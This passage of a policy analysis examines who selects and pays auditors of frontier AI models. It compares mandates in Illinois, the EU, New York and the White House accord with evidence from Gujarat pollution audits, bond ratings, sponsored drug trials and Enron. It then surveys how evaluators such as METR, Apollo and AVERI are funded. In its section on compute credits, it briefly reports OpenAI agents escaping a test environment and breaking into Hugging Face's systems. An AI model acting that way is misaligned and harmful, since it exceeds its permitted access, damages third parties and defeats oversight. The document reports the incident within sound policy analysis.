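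The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. A code of practice from July 2025 adds that requirement for developers that sign it. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

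Signatories of the code commit to testing the model for systemic risks themselves and to having adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test it as well. The code requires evidence about the model, which the Illinois Act does not. However, the code does not require the evaluators to give an overall opinion on whether the company complied.

The developer does not need external evaluators in two cases. The first is that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full assessment. The developer largely decides this through its own analysis. The second is that the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are already struggling to keep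 up with new releases, so developers may need this second exception quite often.

The code gives more protection to evaluators who study a model after its release. Signatories agree not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The developer's disclosure policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Illinois gives its auditors no comparable right to publish.

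The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer does not choose the examiner. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has already led to published audits of very large technology companies. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company met its legal duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society. The audit may consider a general-purpose model built into the service, but it is not an audit of that model.

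Its conflict rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. No auditor can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and fees cannot depend on the result.

The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. The company may redact the version it publishes, but it must send the complete report to the Commission. European regulators can therefore compare the complete report with the published version, which the Illinois Attorney General may be unable to do.

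The first reports came out in late November 2024, and a second round followed a year later. They included negative opinions on some of the largest platforms, so auditors whom the platforms had chosen and paid were willing to find fault in public. However, the overall opinion is a crude measure, because the Commission's audit rules make it negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform that failed one duty out of dozens can get the same result as one that failed many.

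### Two proposals for a federal law

The draft Great American AI Act would have the US government license private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers. A licensing authority can reject auditors who lack the skills or have conflicts of interest. In Illinois, nobody screens auditors this way. Stopping developers from choosing the most lenient licensed auditor would also require the authority to review auditors' work and be prepared to withdraw licences.

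In October 2026 Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under that bill, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A broad federal override could cancel Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit begins.

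Both texts are still proposals. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding". Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it.

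The accord, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and give an internal team the power to make sure the monitoring works. The company will then partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A committee of independent board members will receive the reports.

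The auditor again checks whether the company's own controls work, and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. The accord does not define independence, and in the text that Free Press Journal quotes, the auditor reports to the board committee, not the public. The words "or evaluator" also allow a company to hire someone who runs tests but gives no overall conclusion.

The companies set dates on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim for the board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline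 for finishing their work.

The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor up to a month before settling the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. This could be useful if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later be judging its own advice. The December wording is also vaguer than September's. "Monitor model safety" could mean continuous oversight of the models or just the original task of checking controls.

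The accord may still matter, because it could get auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires it. The signatories also left open the possibility of a law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. If Congress codified them, these companies' early contracts with auditors could become the model for other companies' contracts.

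### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who selects the examiner? | Who pays? | What does the examiner check? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yes, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Compliance with Section 10 of the Act and the developer's framework | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes, but no audit required | Developer, if it uses one | Not specified | Not specified | How far outside evaluators were involved |
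| New York A. 11636 | No, a bill | Developer, from a state-accredited pool from 2029 | Developer | Compliance with the framework, redactions and public statements | The verifier's summary |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law | Developer | Not specified; in practice the developer | The model's systemic risks | Summaries of the developer's documents, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
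| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Platform | Platform | Compliance with the platform's legal duties | A redacted report and the company's response |
| White House accord | No | Developer | Not specified | Whether the developer's controls work | No publication promised |

In every row that provides for an outside examiner, the audited company chooses it, although New York's bill would limit the choice.

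### Is there a standard to audit against?

NetChoice and TechNet, two US trade associations for technology companies, object that no accepted standard exists for auditing frontier models. If they are right, mandatory audits could be expensive and the public could learn little from them. Each auditor would use its own criteria, so readers could not compare reports, and a developer could be penalised for failing a test that nobody had agreed on.

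The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that in the United States normally refers to audits of financial statements. Those standards explain how to collect evidence and stay objective, but not how to judge whether a company properly tested a model for biological risks.

One reply is that accountants already have one of the two kinds of standard an audit needs: general rules for giving assurance about matters other than financial accounts. Firms used one such standard, the international ISAE 3000, for audits under the Digital Services Act. There is no agreement on the other kind, which would cover how safe a model should be and which tests can establish that. An Illinois auditor does not strictly need that agreement, because the audit measures the developer against the Illinois Act and the developer's own framework.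 If the developer promised in its framework to run a test before release, the auditor can check whether the test took place.

This answers the objection only for a narrower audit, which can check specific promises but not vague ones and doesn't assess whether the promises were good enough. The objection is therefore much stronger against an audit that claims to certify a model as safe than against the audit that Illinois has required.

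Governments can also write the missing rules before the audits start. The Commission adopted detailed rules on methods and reporting before the first platform audits were due. New York's bill would require regulations by July 2028, six months before accreditation would become compulsory, and yearly reviews to keep up with the science. However, an early standard might still be bad. New York City gave auditors of hiring tools an exact formula, but readers still could not compare the auditors' figures.

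Waiting for the industry to agree on audit standards can also slow their development. Auditors develop standards partly by doing audits and arguing about the results, and developers have little reason to hurry if the lack of a standard keeps auditors out. The Illinois Act leaves time for this work but gives no state agency the job of setting audit standards. Unless the legislature changes that, developers and the auditors they hire will work out what "substantially complied" means, and a court may get to decide only if the Attorney General sues.

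## Do auditors report differently when the audited company pays them?

In other fields, examiners have often reported more favourably on companies that paid them. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors filed far fewer false readings for factories that could no longer choose or pay them. The same reform introduced checks on the auditors' work, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid them. No comparable test of AI evaluators appears to exist.

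### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. The factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in each of three seasons, take air and water readings, and report to the state's pollution regulator. A firm could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports, and it could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the EU's Digital Services Act.

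*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes pollution audits whose results nobody involved trusted. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors had presumably skipped some measurements and made up the numbers. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

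Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The study covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half stayed under the ordinary arrangement, and a random draw put the rest under new rules with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
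- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" typically took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

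Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that were under the ordinary arrangement, which gave the researchers approximately accurate figures for both groups.

At the ordinary plants, the auditors' reports differed greatly from the back-checks. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, compared with 59% in the back-checks. They placed 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% were in that range in the back-checks. A reading slightly under the limit shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

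The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not eliminate them. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard at a plant under the new system than at one that had hired it directly. Firms that were willing to write false reports for plants that hired them directly wrote more accurate ones under the new system, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

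Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and a few extreme readings at ordinary plants enlarged the estimate. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings that met the legal standard barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the standard. It rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

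### Why the experiment cannot credit payment alone

Every plant under the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks at the same time, and the accuracy bonus a year later. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditor but the factory still chose it, a lenient auditor would still get more work. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could take the extra money and still invent numbers.

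Checking and bonuses may each have had their own effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of the second year. This comparison was not randomised, so something else that changed at that time could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms became more accurate after a recent back-check at ordinary plants, which still chose and paid their auditors. A credible threat of checking may therefore improve an audit even when the payment arrangement stays the same.

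The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for changing several incentives together than for moving the auditor's fee into a central fund and changing nothing else.

Gujarat's later reform separated who bears the cost of an audit from who controls the money. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator approved a revised scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, with random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL explains that software now assigns the auditors and that factories pay a fixed cost. Factories therefore pay for their audits but cannot shop around or bargain over the fee. In the experiment, though, auditors were paid from a fund raised for the study, so the results may not carry over fully to a permanent scheme. Duflo and colleagues also warn that back-checkers might begin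 to collude with auditors over time.

India's national rules adopt only part of this design. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), call for random assignment of auditors to projects. But they also list audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's duties, without explaining how this is compatible with random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid, despite what happened in Gujarat.

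### Bond ratings before and after the switch

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same switch in 1974. Between the two switches, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, often to rate the same bond.

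*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. The average increase in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and save it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

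A general change in the bond market would probably have affected both agencies. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, where a conflict of interest should have the largest effect. The study isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment does, although the change in who paid also gave issuers bargaining power. But it has no equivalent of a back-check, so it doesn't establish that the higher ratings were wrong. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

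Investors have their own interests, which may bias the ratings they pay for. Fazeli (2020) found in an unpublished draft, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make it cheaper for some investors to hold highly rated bonds, so they benefit when a high-yield bond is rated well. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the investor client's position also biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company's own investors were sophisticated. Both findings are preliminary, but they are a reason to ask what any payer wants before assuming its funding is neutral.

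### Sponsored medical trials

Drug and medical device companies pay for much of the research on whether their products work. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

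Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first result and low for the second. The estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to show a difference.

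The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most items in the usual checklist of errors, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions were less likely to agree with their own results. Cochrane infers that the bias enters in ways the checklist does not cover. For instance, a sponsor could run an otherwise sound trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative. Part of the gap between sponsored and other studies might also be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund products they already expect to succeed.

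Newer evidence looks similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The most cited trials are not typical, and trials with other funders may study different questions. Still, the 80% rate shows that adding a second funder does not guarantee an unfavourable result.

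A sponsor usually has more control over a trial than a company has over its auditor, because the sponsor may design the study or employ some of the authors. The medical evidence therefore applies better to AI evaluations in which the developer sets the scope than to audits against fixed rules.

### Enron and the rules that followed

US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to pay for audits of their accounts. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes two failures under this arrangement. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron, which later cut its reported profits by $650 million and collapsed. WorldCom, another Andersen client, cut its reported profits by $9 billion. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior managers overruled the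 group's recommendations on Enron.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets, had anticipated part of the problem. In 2000 it proposed banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied against the ban, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to weaken it. The SEC agreed to a compromise that let auditors keep selling consulting as long as their clients disclosed the fees. The disclosure rule did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

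Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a board to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish them, and it banned auditors from selling several other services to their audit clients. It also required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit every five years. Companies could still keep the same audit firm, and they continued to pay for their audits. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had supported requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress did not adopt that requirement.

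It is hard to tell how much these rules improved audits. The Act changed several things at once, including the criminal penalties for executives, so a later fall in misreporting would not show which change had worked. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that the changes concerned the appearance of independence more than the reality, but they were judging the rules' design, not measuring their effects. More than a decade after the scandals, *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, said that the limits on other services seemed "to be working." A period without another Enron is weak evidence for that opinion, since auditors' failures can take years to come to light.

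### How payment can change a judgement

The simplest way for a company to get a favourable audit is to choose a lenient auditor. If ten auditors are equally honest but differ in how they treat doubtful cases, a company can hire the one most likely to approve. Published audits can then become more favourable without any auditor changing how they report. Gujarat's factories could choose their auditors this way, and the low audit prices suggest that some did.

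Auditors may also fear losing the client. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that a company is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large audit firm can survive the loss of one client, but the partner responsible for that account may lose much of their standing and income. As of 2006, however, there was only indirect evidence that a company's power to hire and fire its auditor makes audits worse.

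An auditor that also sells other services to a client loses more income if that client leaves. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 66% of the revenue and 70% of the profits of the largest accounting firms. A firm could then benefit from charging little for an audit to win consulting work. Some studies found that high consulting fees biased audits, while others disputed this.

The fourth mechanism can operate without bad intent. People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike than in evidence they like, and usually don't notice they're doing it. Moore and colleagues call the gradual result "moral seduction". If an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, rejecting a slightly worse one the next year would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong.

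*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who were told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for an outside investor. Imagining the role was enough to produce this modest difference, since there was no real client or fee. All the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen and knew the study was about bias, which probably made them more careful than usual.

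In a follow-up experiment with members of the public, some participants advised the buyer of a fictional company and others advised the seller. They then privately estimated the company's value and could earn extra money by matching a panel of experts, who had valued it at $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million.

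These private estimates did not clearly differ among advisers who received a flat fee, a share of the gains or the prospect of more work. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the audit's result will stop outright rewards for a clean report but won't make the auditor neutral.

### The case for making companies pay

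The best argument for having companies pay is fairness. A developer that creates a risk and profits from it should pay to have it examined, rather than taxpayers. Funding from companies also grows with the industry, whereas a government may cut an agency's budget just as the work increases. Neither argument is a reason to let companies choose their auditors. Gujarat's current scheme fully meets the fairness argument, because factories there pay for audits but have no say in who audits them.

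Supporters of company payment also argue that auditors have reputations to protect. An auditor's approval is valuable only if other people believe it, so a firm that sells its signature should eventually go out of business. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. The effect was far too weak to keep auditors honest, perhaps because many factories wanted a cheap certificate and the regulator ignored the reports anyway. Arthur Andersen had a famous name and many investors relying on its work, but it lost its business only after those investors had lost their money.

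Liability has a similar weakness. Auditors should be more careful if they can be sued, but a lawsuit is uncertain and may come years later, while an unhappy client can leave this year. Moore and colleagues add that a 1995 US law, passed with the accounting industry's support, reduced what auditors could owe in securities fraud cases. Liability probably helps most when harm is easy to trace to a particular audit and the auditor has enough money or insurance to pay.

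The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that credit ratings paid for by the bond issuer give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that bonds with better ratings defaulted less often even during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. This shows that the agencies could rank bonds in roughly the right order, but not that the grades were right, because raising every grade by one step would not change the order. In an AI audit, the grade itself usually matters more than the ranking, since the public wants to know whether a model is safe enough, not just whether it is safer than a rival's.

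### How far the comparison carries over to AI

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) observes that the audited company also pays for most outside audits of algorithms. It proposes a scale of auditor independence that ranks these auditors above a company's own staff, but below auditors who are appointed and paid by another party and have enforceable rights of access. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, and "substantially complied" is the kind of unclear standard on which the professional auditors Moore studied gave different answers for different clients. The researchers who audited pymetrics were paid in advance through a university grant, which reduced the fear of losing a fee, but the company could still pick its examiners.

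AI auditing differs from the Gujarat case in three important ways, the most obvious being the number of clients. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a handful of developers train the most capable AI models. An auditor with 50 equal clients loses 2% of its income if one leaves, while an auditor with five loses 20%. The small numbers also make lenient auditors harder to spot. A regulator with hundreds of randomly assigned audits can notice that one firm passes nearly everyone, but with six audits a year it can't tell a lenient auditor from one that happened to be assigned the safer developers.

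Random assignment would still be possible, but it would cost more. A new auditor needs time to understand a developer's systems, and some auditors may lack the skills or security clearance for the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, but a long assignment also risks letting the auditor and client become close.

AI auditors also have no agreed way to measure what they audit. Gujarat's particulate limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people could measure the same chimney and get similar answers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than 66% of the audits it covered were only concepts or proposals. It concludes that the field lacks clearly defined auditors and stable standards, and that its audits look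 more like evaluations. An auditor could therefore please a developer without inventing a number, by choosing an easy test or stopping early, much as a medical trial can use a weak comparison. An outsider would find it much harder to prove that anything was wrong.

Finally, nobody has a cheap way to back-check AI audits. Duflo and colleagues put the total extra cost of Gujarat's reform, including pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant. Repeating a long evaluation of an AI model takes scarce specialists, a great deal of computing power and the developer's cooperation. AI is easier to recheck in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could later rerun a random fifth of the tests on that copy. This would catch invented or careless results but not a poor choice of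 tests, so someone would also have to review the audit's scope.

No published study appears to compare the findings of AI evaluators paid by developers with those of evaluators paid by someone else. Such a comparison would be difficult even if every report were available, because evaluators test different models with different access, and developers may invite evaluators they expect to be friendly. The New York hiring audits show that some clients withhold unfavourable results. This makes the published record look better, but it doesn't show that payment changed any auditor's judgement.

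Researchers could run an experiment like the one on accountants. They would give qualified evaluators the same test records and the same draft safety claim, tell half of them that their client was the developer and the other half that it was a regulator, and compare how many in each group accepted the claim. The experiment would not capture the pressure of a real contract, but it would cost far less than repeating the evaluations.

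## Who can fund audits, and what does each source of money put at risk?

Every source of money makes an auditor dependent on somebody. Fees tie it to the developers it examines. Donations tie it to a few wealthy people, some of whom have invested in those developers, and public money ties it to politicians. The safest arrangements prevent a developer from choosing its auditor or cutting off the money, even if the developer pays. For general-purpose models, such arrangements are still proposals, and the best-known outside evaluators rely on donations, fees and free computing power.

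*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and about 166 came from outside evaluators. Some of these evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The rest of the funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose.

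### Fees from the developer

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo to refusing work if the pay depends on the outcome, and to taking no grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organisation don't take part in evaluating that organisation's models. The policy doesn't state Apollo's fees, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from any one developer.

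These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but the developer still chooses Apollo and can choose someone else next time.

The fairness argument for making companies pay also applies to evaluators. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers for work to avoid subsidising private companies. In January, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, because it expected that a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026).

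The change brought Apollo new investors, led by the firm 50Y, and a separate product team that is building software to monitor AI agents. Apollo wants its first customers to be companies that lead in developing or using agents, so it could sell software to a developer whose models it also evaluates. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it both audited Enron and sold it consulting. Apollo has reserved two board seats, one of which will exist only when the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first. These directors could stop Apollo from abandoning safety work for profit, but a board is poorly suited to keeping a single evaluation impartial.

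More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer. They want each developer to rely on evaluators that have no other significant business with that developer and accept no payment that depends on the findings, though ordinary fees would still be allowed. They also want evaluators to have funding they can count on after an unflattering report, but do not say who should provide it.

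### Free computing credits

Some evaluators take no cash from AI developers but accept free use of their models. METR has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. AVERI, a think tank that promotes auditing, accepts credits for using the models but no cash from their developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

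Those credits can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens and that OpenAI paid for the credits. An evaluator that ran ten inquiries of that size in a year and paid for them itself would need $4 million for tokens alone.

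Credits are less corrupting than fees in one way, because they can't be used to pay salaries. But a developer that limits credits can limit how many trials an evaluator runs, and an evaluator will miss more failures with fewer trials. Evaluators can avoid this by buying tokens themselves, but only for models on public sale. Access to an unreleased model depends on the developer no matter who pays, so free credits add little to the power the developer already has.

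A fixed allowance that the developer cannot reduce during an audit would solve most of the problem. The EU code of practice partly addresses this by asking signatories to give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks.

### Philanthropy

METR depends mainly on donations. It thanks more than a dozen donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy.

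METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. In an earlier, undated appeal for funds, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

AVERI still accepts these gifts. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that it had donations from current and former non-executive employees of the developers. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, called them "people who know where the bodies are buried" and said they wanted more accountability. METR's rule is safer for an organisation that judges particular companies. AVERI needs the rule less because it does not plan to conduct audits, although it wants to shape the standards auditors will use.

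AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff for two years, a budget of about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. Evaluators are expensive to run because the people they need could work for a developer instead. METR said in an appeal for funds that its fundraising limited its recruiting. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models and has sought donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, says it regularly competes with top AI labs for staff.

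Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded several organisations in this field. It gave Redwood Research $36.6 million that month, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $22.7 million gift from Coefficient in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Coefficient also gave to AVERI, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it among FAR.AI's main backers. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an earlier grant, made under the old name. If Coefficient lost interest in AI, several supposedly separate organisations would have to cut staff at the same time.

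According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's predecessor got about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since spread its funding to avoid depending on any single source. The newsletter adds that METR still depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. Donors who pay an evaluator's salaries cannot make developers grant that access.

The best argument for philanthropic funding is that it got the work done. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argues that government would never have moved as fast, and that "you don't necessarily want [developers] regulating themselves." Donations paid for people who were ready to investigate when OpenAI's agents broke out, and let METR publish its criticism of Anthropic's risk report without worrying about losing a fee.

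### Do donors' stakes in AI companies matter?

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that putting a charity between an AI company and its evaluator does not make the evaluator independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that fund the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust pollution inspectors funded in the same way by oil companies' investors.

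When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. All three have also funded AI evaluation. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply nearly all of Coefficient's money. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn is a main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists both organisations as supporters. The 2021 announcement confirms that the three invested in Anthropic but doesn't show what any of them holds now. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also trains advanced models.

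Some critics object to auditors' ties rather than to shareholdings. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also criticized individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to identify which giving does the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

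These criticisms suggest opposite biases. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer evaluators who go easy on the company, while one who thinks AI could wipe out humanity might prefer evaluators who are quick to find danger. Some donors may fit both descriptions, so it is hard to predict which way the money would push a finding, and the two pressures won't necessarily cancel out.

METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies, bars gifts from their employees, and discloses in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. The test in its policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of its staff's conflicts would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to donors and doubts that the field passes it. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" but acknowledges that it works on many of the same issues as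 the OpenAI Foundation.

Bak-Coleman also expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That would stop a donor from profiting personally, but the charity would still have more to give away when the company did well. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives away 5% of its assets each year. If a damning audit halved the share price, the foundation's yearly giving would fall from $50 million to $25 million. An evaluator that relied on those grants would have a reason to hesitate before publishing such an audit, even if the foundation never contacted it about the findings.

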